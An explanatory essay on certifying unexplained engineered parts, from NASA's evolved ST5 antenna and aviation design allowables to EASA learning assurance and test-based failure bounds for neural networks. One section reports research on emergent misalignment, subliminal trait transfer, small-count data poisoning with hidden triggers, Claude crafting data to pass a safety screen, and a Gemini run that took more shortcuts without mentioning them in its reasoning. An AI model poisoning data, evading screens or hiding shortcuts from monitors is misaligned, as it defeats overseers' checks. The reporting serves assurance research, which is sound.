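# What assuring unexplained engineered parts teaches about certifying AI systems

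## What it means to certify something nobody can explain

Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that a product, such as an aircraft, is safe enough for a stated use. A product's designers can usually say why each piece has the form it has. But engineers also put into service some parts whose shape came from an optimizer, a program that searches through candidate designs for one that scores well against a numerical target. Such a part is unexplained if nobody can give a reason for each of its features. Neural networks, the technology behind most current AI, also come from an optimizer, and nobody understands most of their inner workings. Engineers have working methods for accepting unexplained parts, and regulators could borrow from them when deciding whether a neural network may steer a car or help land an aircraft. How much they can borrow depends on what exactly is missing when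 something is unexplained.

### The Space Technology 5 antenna

In March 2006 NASA launched three satellites of about 25 kg each on a mission called Space Technology 5 (ST5). Each carried a radio antenna that a computer program had designed. *The New Millennium Program Space Technology 5 (ST-5) Mission*, a paper by mission staff Webb, Carlisle and Slavin, compares the antenna to a little tree bent out of a paper clip.

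The antenna's requirements were numerical, and *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) lists the main ones. The antenna had to transmit at 8,470 MHz and receive at 7,209.125 MHz, weigh less than 165 grams, and measure less than 15.24 cm (six inches) in both diameter and height. Its gain had to be at least 0 decibels at every angle from 40 to 80 degrees off its axis, so in those directions it had to radiate at least as strongly as an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. It also needed a good impedance match, to keep power from reflecting back into the feed line. Engineers measure the match as the ratio of the highest voltage along the line to the lowest, which is 1 when no power is reflected. The limits were 1.2 for transmitting and 1.5 for receiving, equivalent to about 0.8 and 4 percent of the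 power reflected.

To find a shape, the group used evolutionary algorithms, programs that breed designs in rough imitation of natural selection. In one of them each candidate was a short list of drawing commands, such as "add a wire of this length and thickness" or "turn by this angle". Carrying out the commands produced one arm, and three rotated copies completed a four-armed antenna. A physics simulator calculated how the antenna would radiate, and a formula turned the result into a single score to be as low as possible:

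F = (impedance score) × (gain score) × (outlier score)

The impedance score grew quickly once the voltage ratios passed their targets. For the gain score, the program checked directions five degrees apart and added up every shortfall below 0.5 decibels, a target half a decibel stricter than the requirement, to allow for errors in the simulation. The outlier score added a fixed penalty for each direction where the gain was not above zero. Because wire cannot be bent perfectly, the program scored each design several times with small random errors in the angles and wire thickness, and kept the worst result. It held 200 designs at a time, favoured the better ones, altered them at random and repeated the process. According to a NASA release carried by SpaceNews, the first search examined millions of designs in about ten hours on 120 personal computers.

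The team built the best design and measured it in an anechoic chamber, a room lined to absorb radio echoes. Lohn and colleagues report full compliance, although the measured voltage ratios were slightly above the limits, which they attributed to a mismatch in the test equipment. They also noticed that the winning list of commands was needlessly long, with runs of up to a dozen rotations where two are enough to set the angle between two wires. They thought expert designers would probably never have drawn such a shape. A contractor had designed a conventional helical antenna for the same mission. It did not strictly meet the written gain requirement, but the managers accepted it because it came closer to a second list of properties they wanted but did not require.

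Then the satellites' planned orbit changed. NASA had meant them to ride as secondary passengers on a large rocket, into an equatorial orbit reaching about 35,000 km. No ride was available, and in early 2004 the project switched to a smaller rocket and a polar orbit between 300 and 4,500 km up. The evolved antennas were already in flight-qualification testing by then, according to a NASA summary, *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*. The first antenna's gain fell steeply within about 20 degrees of its axis. That would have been harmless in the equatorial orbit, but in the polar orbit the satellites needed strong gain straight up to reach a ground station in Antarctica, so the same antenna no longer suited the mission. The team mainly changed the scoring formula, reran the search, and within a month had designed, built and tested two new antennas.

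One of the two antennas went to space on the ST5 mission. *Space Technology 5*, by Carlisle and Webb, describes how every component went through full qualification and acceptance tests. The assembled satellites were then tested for electromagnetic interference, random vibration, shock, heat and cold in vacuum, mass, and magnetism. Three copies of the antenna flew between March 22 and June 30, 2006. *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008) describes them as the first evolved hardware in space, and Carlisle and Webb write that they performed very well. Each satellite also had a conventional helical antenna on its opposite face, so the evolved one was never the only antenna on board.

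### Three explanations that can be missing

When people call a thing unexplained, they may mean that nobody knows why it has its shape, what makes it work, or what it will do in every use. Only the antenna's shape was unexplained.

Even that gap was partial, because engineers chose the basic form, a single-wire antenna, from past experience, and the algorithm searched for good arrangements only within the space they had defined (Hornby, Globus and colleagues, 2006, *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms*). Nobody can give a reason for a particular bend, except that the design containing it scored well.

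The physics was well established. Maxwell's equations, the nineteenth-century laws of electromagnetism, give the radio field produced by currents in any arrangement of wire, including one that looks absurd. The search depended on this. Hornby and colleagues expect evolutionary design to help wherever fast and accurate simulators exist, meaning fields where somebody has already worked out the physics. The antenna also had no other function that could go wrong, and its requirements were few enough to write down. It had to work at two frequencies and over a range of directions, and to withstand a launch and some months of heat and cold.

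### How a neural network gets its behaviour

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. A picture or a sentence goes in as a list of numbers. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by stored constants, called weights, and adds up the products. In the simplest common design, it then passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Units feed other units in layers, and the numbers from the last layer are the output, perhaps a label for the picture or a probability for each possible next word.

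The weights start out random, and training software adjusts them. It runs the network on an example and computes the loss, a single number for how far the output was from the wanted one. It then uses calculus to work out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After very many rounds with different examples, the network does well on those examples and usually on similar ones it wasn't trained on. The loss plays the same role that F did for the antenna. For a language model, the basic loss measures how badly the network predicts the next piece of a text, and developers usually train the model further on answers that people or other programs have graded. Developers write the loss, design the layout of the units and choose the examples, but they do not write the behaviour that the search arrives at.

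Anyone with the file can read every weight, but that does not settle what the network does. A specification covers whole classes of input (whenever the runway is in view, give its position to within so many metres), while a weight is a single unnamed multiplier used in the calculation for many unrelated inputs. In a network built only from the simple units above, each unit passes on either its total or zero. For one fixed pattern of on and off, the whole network reduces to a plain formula that a person could write out. A hundred units have 2^100 possible patterns, around 10^30, and large models have far more than a hundred units. A given network may use only a small share of its patterns, but nobody has a list of which ones, or a summary of what their formulas do together. Researchers have worked out parts of how some networks compute their outputs, and people disagree about whether a certifier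 should insist on knowing more.

So a network can lack all three explanations. No one can say why a given weight has its value. The arithmetic is completely known, but it gives only the output for an input somebody actually runs, so it is not equivalent to Maxwell's equations. No accepted theory derives reliable claims about untried inputs from the weights of a large network. Whether the use is known depends on the network's job. Engineers can describe the use of a network that only estimates the distance to a runway, but not that of a general-purpose model, whose users choose its tasks.

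In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), two specialists in safety-critical software, divide the problem in much the same place. They argue that with any machine learning, engineers struggle to specify how the system works and to verify that it meets its safety requirements. Foundation models are harder still because developers offer them as components for many different applications, and nobody can properly describe the environment, requirements or hazards until somebody picks an application.

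### Assurance, qualification and certification

Assurance means justifying the belief that a system's failures will stay below a stated bound. Qualification means showing that a part, material or process meets its requirements before anyone uses it. The ST5 antennas went through qualification, and NASA made the decision to fly them on its own mission. In certification, as defined at the start, an authority accepts the product on behalf of other people.

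The legal definition of certification is narrower than the everyday idea. The European Union's aviation safety regulation, whose opening definitions appear in *Article 1* (2018) from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), defines certification as recognition, after an appropriate assessment, that a product, part, person or organisation complies with the applicable requirements. The U.S. Code's *Type certificates* requires the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to find that an aircraft "is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly", and meets the regulations and minimum standards. The phrase "properly designed" leaves open what evidence would establish it, though it might sound like a demand for reasons.

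Compliance protects people only if the requirements cover the dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify a system against its safety requirements, even though the industry relies on fairly elementary code review and testing. They trace modern aviation's failures to the requirements themselves, and cite the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, where nobody had dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. This is a problem for AI because general-purpose models lack good requirements.

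European rules and the American ones in eCFR's *Applicability and definitions* both define a "product" as an aircraft, an engine or a propeller. EASA's *SECTION I* (2018) requires a type certificate for a product's design. The American rules class materials, parts, components, processes and appliances as "articles". Bloomfield and Rushby write that the FAA certifies only airplanes, engines and propellers, because hazards lie in the environment and a component on its own has none. Software is accepted as part of a specific function in a specific airplane, and good development practice matters for it as good metal matters for a bracket.

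American law allows type certificates for some appliances, the European definition of certification explicitly mentions parts, and the FAA authorises firms to make articles that meet a minimum standard. But FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)* states that installing such an article needs a separate approval, which requires showing that the article meets the requirements of a particular aircraft model. Europe treats software similarly. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance* recognises an industry standard, DO-178C, as one way to develop it, and an applicant who prefers another way needs EASA's approval for the product or article in question. A certificate that covered a neural network for any use would have no real precedent in this system. The first ST5 antenna illustrates the problem with such a certificate, because it met every requirement for an orbit that NASA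 then abandoned.

### The comparison, and the evidence a certifier can use

The strongest version of the comparison starts from the fact that optimizers find networks the way one found the antenna, by improving a score. Nobody could justify the antenna's bends one by one, but NASA flew it because engineers had written down what it had to do and had tested built copies. Certification under aviation law also depends on compliance in a stated use. On this argument, a certifier can ask for justified reasons to believe that a network's failures in its stated use will be rare enough, without asking why each weight has its value.

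This works well for the missing reasons behind the shape, but less well for the other two gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby write that engineers show an implementation meets its specification largely by understanding how it works in every circumstance, which they can seldom do for learned behaviour. The people who tested the antenna had that understanding, but those who test a network need a substitute. One candidate is a guard, a simpler and separately assured component that checks the network while it runs.

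The possible substitutes, and the evidence that engineers already use for hardware, fall into eight kinds:

- making: control and records of the steps that produced the thing, which for hardware can go as far as qualifying a whole process
- sampling: trials on cases drawn from the expected use, with a count of the failures
- theory: a law that extends results to cases nobody tested, as Maxwell's equations did for the antenna
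- experiment: changing one condition on purpose and measuring what follows, as when testers heat and cool a satellite in vacuum
- provocation: trying to make the thing fail, by shaking it hard or, with software, by hunting for inputs that break it
- inspection: examining the finished article, as ST5's engineers did when they recorded each component's magnetic signature
- limits: restricting where and how people may use the thing, and adding safeguards such as a guard
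- service: the record of what happened in use, which for the evolved antennas came to three copies over about a hundred days, far too little to establish a low failure rate without the physics and the tests behind it

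## Training records: what control of the process shows about a neural network

Manufacturers of critical metal parts often freeze the process, which means that they fix the steps and settings and monitor them. Engineers call this process control, and it lets tests on a few samples count as evidence about later parts. Training a neural network also turns a raw material into a product through chosen steps, and a developer can fix and record those steps, often more exactly than a metalworker can. It is harder to say what we can infer from the records, because nobody has a full list of the training details that matter.

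### Matching training to manufacturing

Many 3D printers for metal build a part by melting thin layers of powder with a laser. If training is compared with this process, the data correspond to the powder. A developer can record where each file came from and who labelled it, and can compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anybody alters the data. Unlike powder, data don't pick up moisture or get used up, so a later run can start from exactly the same material. It is harder to know what to measure. Powder specifications cover properties such as composition and particle size because metallurgists know how these affect strength. Developers screen text for duplicates, private details and abuse, but they have no comparable theory connecting the measured properties of a text collection to the behaviour of a network trained on it.

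The training code and its settings correspond to the laser power and scan speed of a metal printer. The settings include the loss, the size of each adjustment to the weights, and the random seed, a number from which the software generates the starting weights and often the order of the examples. Unlike a laser, which drifts with age, a setting saved in a file stays the same. Even so, two runs from identical files can end with different weights. Large training runs split their sums across many chips, and computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. These differences can grow over many steps. Developers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows training.

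Checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training, can help engineers find problems in a run, but they can't show how much the output of the training process varies. Engineers can test a checkpoint early, and a sudden jump in the loss indicates that something has gone wrong. In manufacturing, variation can be measured with a set of witness specimens, which are separate test pieces made alongside a part. Checkpoints from one run are earlier states of the same network, so even twenty of them amount to one sample of what the process produces. Engineers can't estimate variance from one sample, because the usual formula divides by n − 1, which is zero.

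### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators have worked out in some detail what they want from training records. For conventional airborne software, engineers trace each piece of code to a written requirement and test until they have exercised all the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that neither method works for neural networks, because nobody can trace a weight to a requirement, and a single test case can produce a coverage score of 100 percent, since every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. According to Aviation Today (2021), EASA concluded that assurance had to move to the data and the learning, and that the main difficulty would be guaranteeing adequate performance on operational data the network had never seen.

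The agency's answer is what it calls learning assurance, all the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, and must generalise to new inputs and tolerate disturbances well enough.

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. For machine learning, EASA uses a W, described in *CoDANN II* (2021), a report it wrote with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops such systems. In the first half of the W, engineers specify and collect data to suit the learned component's requirements, train the model, and verify the result. In the second half, they convert the model into a form that runs on the aircraft's computer, verify the converted version,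 and test the assembled system against its original requirements. A separate step provides an independent check of the data and the learning.

The records must let an auditor trace each version of a model from the raw data through the training runs to the file on the aircraft. If a developer changes the computer or the software that runs the model, somebody must work out which parts of the approval need repeating. But EASA does not require anyone to qualify the training process the way a manufacturer qualifies a furnace. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants must qualify the training environment only if they want credit for it, and the agency prefers that they rely on it as little as possible. Approval depends mostly on the finished model, which stays fixed in service.

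The nearest thing to a powder specification is the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the component has to work. For a network that estimates the distance to a runway, these might be ranges of distance, approach angle and light. Developers can then count how much of their data falls in each part of those ranges and collect more where they have little. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, point out that EASA sets objectives for this work without saying which methods would meet them. They propose a table format for recording the domain, and tried it on a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress a large table of precalculated data. The check works only for conditions that someone has listed in the domain table.

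The law here is still unsettled. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, which it presents as aviation's response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The proposed rules cover systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its replies. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

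In June 2026 the agency also released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which sets out its thinking ahead of the rules, and took comments until August 12 (EASA, 2026). The draft adds reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an anonymous essay on the draft's opening chapters, EASA concedes that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, uses the operational design domain as a substitute for the missing trace from behaviour to requirement, and holds that nobody can certify artificial general intelligence at present.

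Industry is writing a standard to go with the rules. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that produce aviation standards, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Its main document is called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared existing standards and guidelines with the committee's list of learning-assurance objectives and found that only three covered more than half of it. Progress on the new standard has been slow. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a set of committee slides, reports about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of December 31.

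The first issue will be narrow. Aviation grades components by the consequences of failure, from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down through B, C and D. The draft goes no higher than level C, and covers only models that learn offline from labelled examples and do not change in service. EASA will not accept learned components at levels A or B for now either. So aviation's experts in process assurance do not yet trust it for the functions where a failure would be worst, even when it is combined with tests of the finished model.

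### Whether a second run gives the same network

Process control is useful in metalworking because the process gives repeatable results. Researchers have tested whether neural network training does too by running it many times and changing only the random seed.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can return many different networks that do equally well on the standard test. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of a common image classifier on the same pictures. All scored about 76 percent on the standard test, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of a percentage point. On pixelated versions of the test pictures, the standard deviation was more than ten times as large. Similarly, networks that grade eye disease from photographs of the retina performed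 alike on the standard test but differed in performance on pictures from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

This matters for certification because a developer would naturally use the ordinary test as an acceptance test. Two networks could pass it with the same score and the same paperwork, and one could still perform considerably worse in a clinic with a different camera.

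Later work on language models gives a more mixed picture. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to five existing ones, for a total of ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights). Training went much the same way across random seeds, except in a few outlier runs. That is reassuring about the process, but the models were tiny by current standards, and a certifier would worry about the outliers.

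Another 2025 paper, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by Zhao, Qin and colleagues, is less reassuring. They trained populations of small networks on tasks that required handling longer inputs than any in the training data. On some tasks the scores fell into two clusters, because the networks learned a method that worked on longer inputs with some random seeds but not with others. The average score therefore described almost none of the networks. Larger networks could seem to acquire the skill suddenly, even though the share of successful seeds had been rising gradually with network size.

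These results are compatible. General language skill seems to come out much the same from run to run, while a particular ability that the training data did not determine may depend on chance. It would be useful to know how much the largest current models vary between runs, but a full run costs so much that developers have little reason to repeat one just to measure the variation.

Software doesn't need a repeatable process. A metalworker has to make every bracket afresh, but a developer trains one network, tests it and ships exact copies, so variation between training runs never reaches a user. The main reason for process control in hardware therefore doesn't apply. However, the copies share every fault, so an input that defeats one defeats all of them. Hardware can fail this way too, as when contaminated powder affects a whole series of parts, but with copied files it is the normal case.

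Copying also stops helping once the developer retrains the network, because the result is a new product. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* names retraining as a source of new certification questions. If training were known to be repeatable, some of the old test results could carry over. Otherwise, the safe course is to test again.

Even an exact copy of a model may not behave identically everywhere. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He and colleagues sent one question to a language model 1,000 times, using settings that should always select the most likely next word. They got 80 different answers. The server had grouped the question with varying numbers of other requests, which changed the order in which it added numbers and therefore how it rounded the results. When they rewrote the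 arithmetic so that the grouping made no difference, all 1,000 answers matched. This makes EASA's insistence on fixing the computer along with the model look sensible.

### Small changes in training with large effects

Freezing a process protects only against changes to the parts that somebody thought to freeze. Manufacturers can also write tolerances, because they know roughly how much a given deviation matters. Several recent experiments suggest that developers of language models often don't know how much a given deviation in training matters.

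In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered programming requests with insecure code and did not warn the user. The examples concerned only code. Afterwards, on a selected set of unrelated questions, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should rule over humans, while the original model never did. When the team kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class, the wider bad behaviour did not appear. An inspector who examined only the code would have found no difference between the two data sets.

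In *Subliminal Learning*, published the same year, Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and used the rest to train a "student", which was a fresh copy of the model the teacher came from. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. When the teacher was misaligned, students gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 percent of a set of open questions, even though the researchers had filtered out suspicious numbers such as 666.

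They also explain part of this mathematically. A simplified version of the argument starts with the shared initial weights, θ₀, and a teacher whose weights have moved a small distance ε in some direction d, to θ₀ + εd. For any given input, let J be the table of how much each output changes per unit change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original ones by about εJd. Now train a student that starts at θ₀ to copy the teacher, measuring the error by its square. The first adjustment to the student's weights points along Jᵀ(εJd), where Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. To see whether this moves the student the teacher's way, multiply the two directions together:

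d · Jᵀ(εJd) = ε‖Jd‖²

A square cannot be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, sideways. This holds for any input, including a request for numbers. The argument covers only one small training step and requires the teacher and student to share a starting point. In the experiments, the effect largely disappeared when they came from different base models. The same file of numbers may therefore be harmless to one model and harmful to another, and inspecting the file alone could not show which.

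Another practice from materials work does not carry over well to data poisoning, the deliberate contamination of training data. A powder specification usually limits an impurity to a fraction of the whole. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters trained from scratch on data that included documents designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They made up about 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. A percentage limit would therefore have let through more than enough poisoned documents, and would have allowed more of them as the data grew.

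Adding clean data does not necessarily help either. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues found that in small models, poisoned data that did little alone could create a hidden trigger once they added clean data that contrasted with it. A plausible explanation is that the model learns from the contrast when the bad behaviour applies. Whatever the explanation, testing the poisoned and clean data separately would miss the effect.

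The obvious precaution is to screen the data for anything that might do harm. In October 2026, Anthropic tried to defeat such a screen. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, by Balcells Obeso and colleagues, describes how they told the company's model Claude to write data that would pass safety screening and still make a small research model misaligned, and let it practise against the screen. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. The result shows that passing a screen is weaker evidence of safety if the supplier could practise against it. Because this was a stress test in which Claude was deliberately trying to beat the screen, it doesn't show how often harmful data would pass when nobody is trying to do so.

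*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published the same month, describes a training error that involved no adversary. Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts in its tasks, but one training run accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before answering. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, so anyone monitoring only the written reasoning would have seen an improvement. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. The mistake resembles an ordinary manufacturing error, such as setting up a machine wrongly, and it damaged one of the instruments that people use to inspect the product.

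### What a good record is worth

Records also let Google connect a change in behaviour to a particular mistake in a particular run. Similarly, a developer who learns that a data source was poisoned can find every model trained on it, if someone recorded each model's sources. Developers can also use records to find errors of kinds they already understand, such as test examples that leaked into the training data or sparse coverage of night landings. A certifier has good reason to refuse a network whose developer can't produce these records.

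A clean record is a much weaker reason to accept a network. Metallurgists also started without a full list of what matters, and learned it partly from failures. Each of the experiments above adds to such a list for neural networks, and developers can now check for insecure code or avoid training a model on the output of untrustworthy models related to it. But much of what the experiments added is hard to turn into a specification. The effect of the insecure code depended on the request around it, the effect of the numbers on which model was trained on them, and the effect of the diluted poison on what else was in the mix. A developer may have to train the network to find out what the data do, whereas a manufacturer can test a batch of powder before deciding which part to make from it.

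A network with one narrow job is easier to assure. If it outputs only a distance, it has no opinions about humanity that could become harmful. Underspecification is still a problem, as the retinal photograph example showed, and so is deliberate poisoning, but someone can check the finished network against its requirements.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is uneasy about ED-324 because the draft focuses on the development process at the expense of the model used in flight. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for properties such as the expected error, the statistical confidence in the output and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and then to show that the deployed system meets them.

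The FAA has already worked through one case with Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. Collins used a small neural network to suggest cruising altitudes to pilots, in place of a more demanding calculation. The function is rated D, and pilots are free to ignore the suggestions. Collins submitted descriptions of the training data and procedure, along with test results for the trained network, and the FAA approved a method for showing compliance that used both the descriptions and the results.

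## Sample tests: how much a count of passes can prove

The FAA accepted test results as part of the evidence from Collins, and the simplest test result is a count of trials and failures. Statisticians can use that count to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate without knowing how the tested thing works, so counting appeals to anyone who has to accept something unexplained. The limit is often weaker than people expect, particularly when there are no failures.

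### The bound from a clean record

Suppose a product fails each trial with an unknown probability p, and that one trial has no influence on the next. It passes a single trial with probability 1 − p, and n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long clean run would take a lot of luck. By convention, engineers often rule out any p that would give such a run less than 5 percent of the time. The largest p they cannot rule out solves

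(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/1,000, or 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. For 99 percent confidence, engineers must replace the 3 with 4.6. If one trial fails, the 3 rises only to about 4.7 at 95 percent confidence.

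The 95 percent describes the method: if the true failure rate were above the limit, fewer than one test campaign in twenty would have no failures. It is not the probability that this particular product is below the limit, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

### Design allowables

Aircraft engineers use the same equation to decide how strong to assume a metal is. A design allowable is a strength value that a stated share of the material exceeds, with stated confidence. *Material strength properties and material design values* (1964), a rule in the American Code of Federal Regulations, sets two levels, both with 95 percent confidence. If a single member carries the load and its failure would make the component lose its structural integrity, 99 percent of the material must exceed the value, which engineers call A-basis. If other members could safely take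 over the load, 90 percent is enough, and the value is called B-basis.

The most cautious way to find a B-basis value is to break n specimens and use the strength of the weakest. Let x be the strength that exactly 90 percent of the material exceeds. The weakest specimen gives a safe value unless all n specimens are stronger than x, which has probability 0.9^n. This first drops below 5 percent at n = 29. For an A-basis value the probability is 0.99^n, and n has to be 299. The same formula gives the 45 samples in the National Academies' *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012) for 95 percent of a population at 90 percent confidence.

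Breaking 299 specimens is expensive, and the method makes little use of most of them. *Statistical Analysis for Static Design Allowable Properties* (Rubadue, 2015) describes the rules of the main American handbook of metal strengths. Under these rules, 100 specimens are enough if the results fit one of two standard families of curves, the Weibull or the Pearson. Every specimen then helps determine the curve's shape, and engineers read the 99 percent point off it. In the simplest version, for strengths that follow a bell curve, the allowable is the average minus k standard deviations. With 30 specimens, k for a B-basis value is about 1.78. It would be 1.28 if engineers knew the average and the spread exactly, and the larger k allows for the uncertainty in estimating them from a small sample.

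The saving depends on the curve being accurate in its lower tail, where there are few specimens to check it against. Rubadue warns that metal strengths do not follow a bell curve, and according to slides from NASA, data on 3D-printed metal may not come from any known distribution.

The specimens also have to represent the material that people will later buy. The handbook calls for its 100 tests to be spread over ten heats (separate melts of metal) and ten production lots, because engineers can learn little about the next melt by testing a hundred bars from one melt. NCAMP (2023), an American programme that publishes shared data on aerospace materials, tested a 3D-printed composite in three batches on two machines. *Statistical Methods for Composite Material Data* (Kloppenborg, 2024) describes software that checks whether batches differ before engineers pool their results, and that has a separate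 method for batches that do.

### Failure rates too small to test

A design allowable concerns the weakest 1 or 10 percent of a material. The failure rates that regulators want for critical aircraft functions are millions of times smaller, and Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what it would take to demonstrate one by testing. They took a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a 10-hour mission. If the failure rate is constant, the average time to a failure is 10 hours divided by one billionth, or 10^10 hours. Running several copies at once shortens the wait in proportion:

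| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these figures understate the testing needed, because a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. An engineer who hoped to see no failures would have to test about three times as long without one to support the same rate.

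Butler and Finelli found an exception. Software that receives only one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to run on each, would need 16 days of testing. They thought this helped little, since a flight-control system handles ten or more inputs a second. Computers are now much faster, and running time may no longer be the obstacle for a small neural network. Ten inputs a second for ten hours makes 360,000 inputs per mission, so the first failure should appear after about 3.6 × 10^14 inputs. A network that needs a tenth of a millisecond per input, running on 1,000 processors, would process them in about 14 months. But someone would have to supply 360 trillion realistic inputs with the right answer to each, and successive camera frames from one landing are nearly identical.

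Assessors can also look for steady improvement in a program's history of repairs. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one experimental program and found that its programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, warns that a repair may introduce a new fault, so the conservative course is to treat the repaired program as new and restart the count of passes. The same caution applies to a retrained neural network.

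Engineers could also run three separately written versions and use the majority output. If each fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. However, when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, coincident failures were far more common than independence would predict. Littlewood attributes this to programmers making similar mistakes and to some inputs being harder for everyone. The failures of networks trained on overlapping data would probably not be much more independent.

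Testing can work when the target is more modest. Littlewood gives figures for a system that acts only on demand, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Testers need about 4,600 demands without a failure to claim with 99 percent confidence that the system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 46,000 to claim at most once in 10,000. The British nuclear industry ran a test of the larger size on the software that protects the Sizewell B reactor, but the test demands did not match those the reactor would make, so the results could not support a direct claim about reliability. Experts weighed the results with other evidence and settled on one failure in 1,000 demands instead of the one in 10,000 originally required. This proved acceptable after engineers re-examined the safety of the whole plant.

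The general limit, as Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini put it, is that a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t₀. One way to derive this is to treat every failure rate as equally plausible before the test. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving a further t hours is then t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. Good evidence from other sources could justify a more favourable starting assumption.

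The same limit applies to hardware. In the National Academies' *Statistical and Data-Driven Methods for Additive Manufacturing Qualification* (2024), Mark Benedict of the Air Force Research Laboratory explains that testing is enough for a printed spacecraft thruster with a service life of ten hours, but the Air Force also has to rely on models for an airframe that must last for decades.

### What the sample represents

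Hardware engineers test some units to learn about others from the same process. When every unit is an exact copy of one model, testers sample inputs instead, and the bound applies only to the operational profile those inputs came from. An operational profile is the mix of inputs and conditions that occur in use, with their frequencies. Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so each trial samples one possible answer as well as one prompt.

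Suppose a developer draws 1,000 prompts at random from the expected use of a chatbot and gets no harmful answers. The failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. If the chatbot handles 100 million requests a day, that would be 300,000 harmful answers a day. The true number might be zero, but to rule out more than one a day, the developer would need to test about 300 million prompts, or three days of traffic, without getting a harmful answer.

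Most safety tests use prompts that their designers wrote or selected as likely to cause trouble, rather than prompts drawn at random. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to sample ordinary use before release in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took past ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and for GPT-5.4 the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the rates in actual use.

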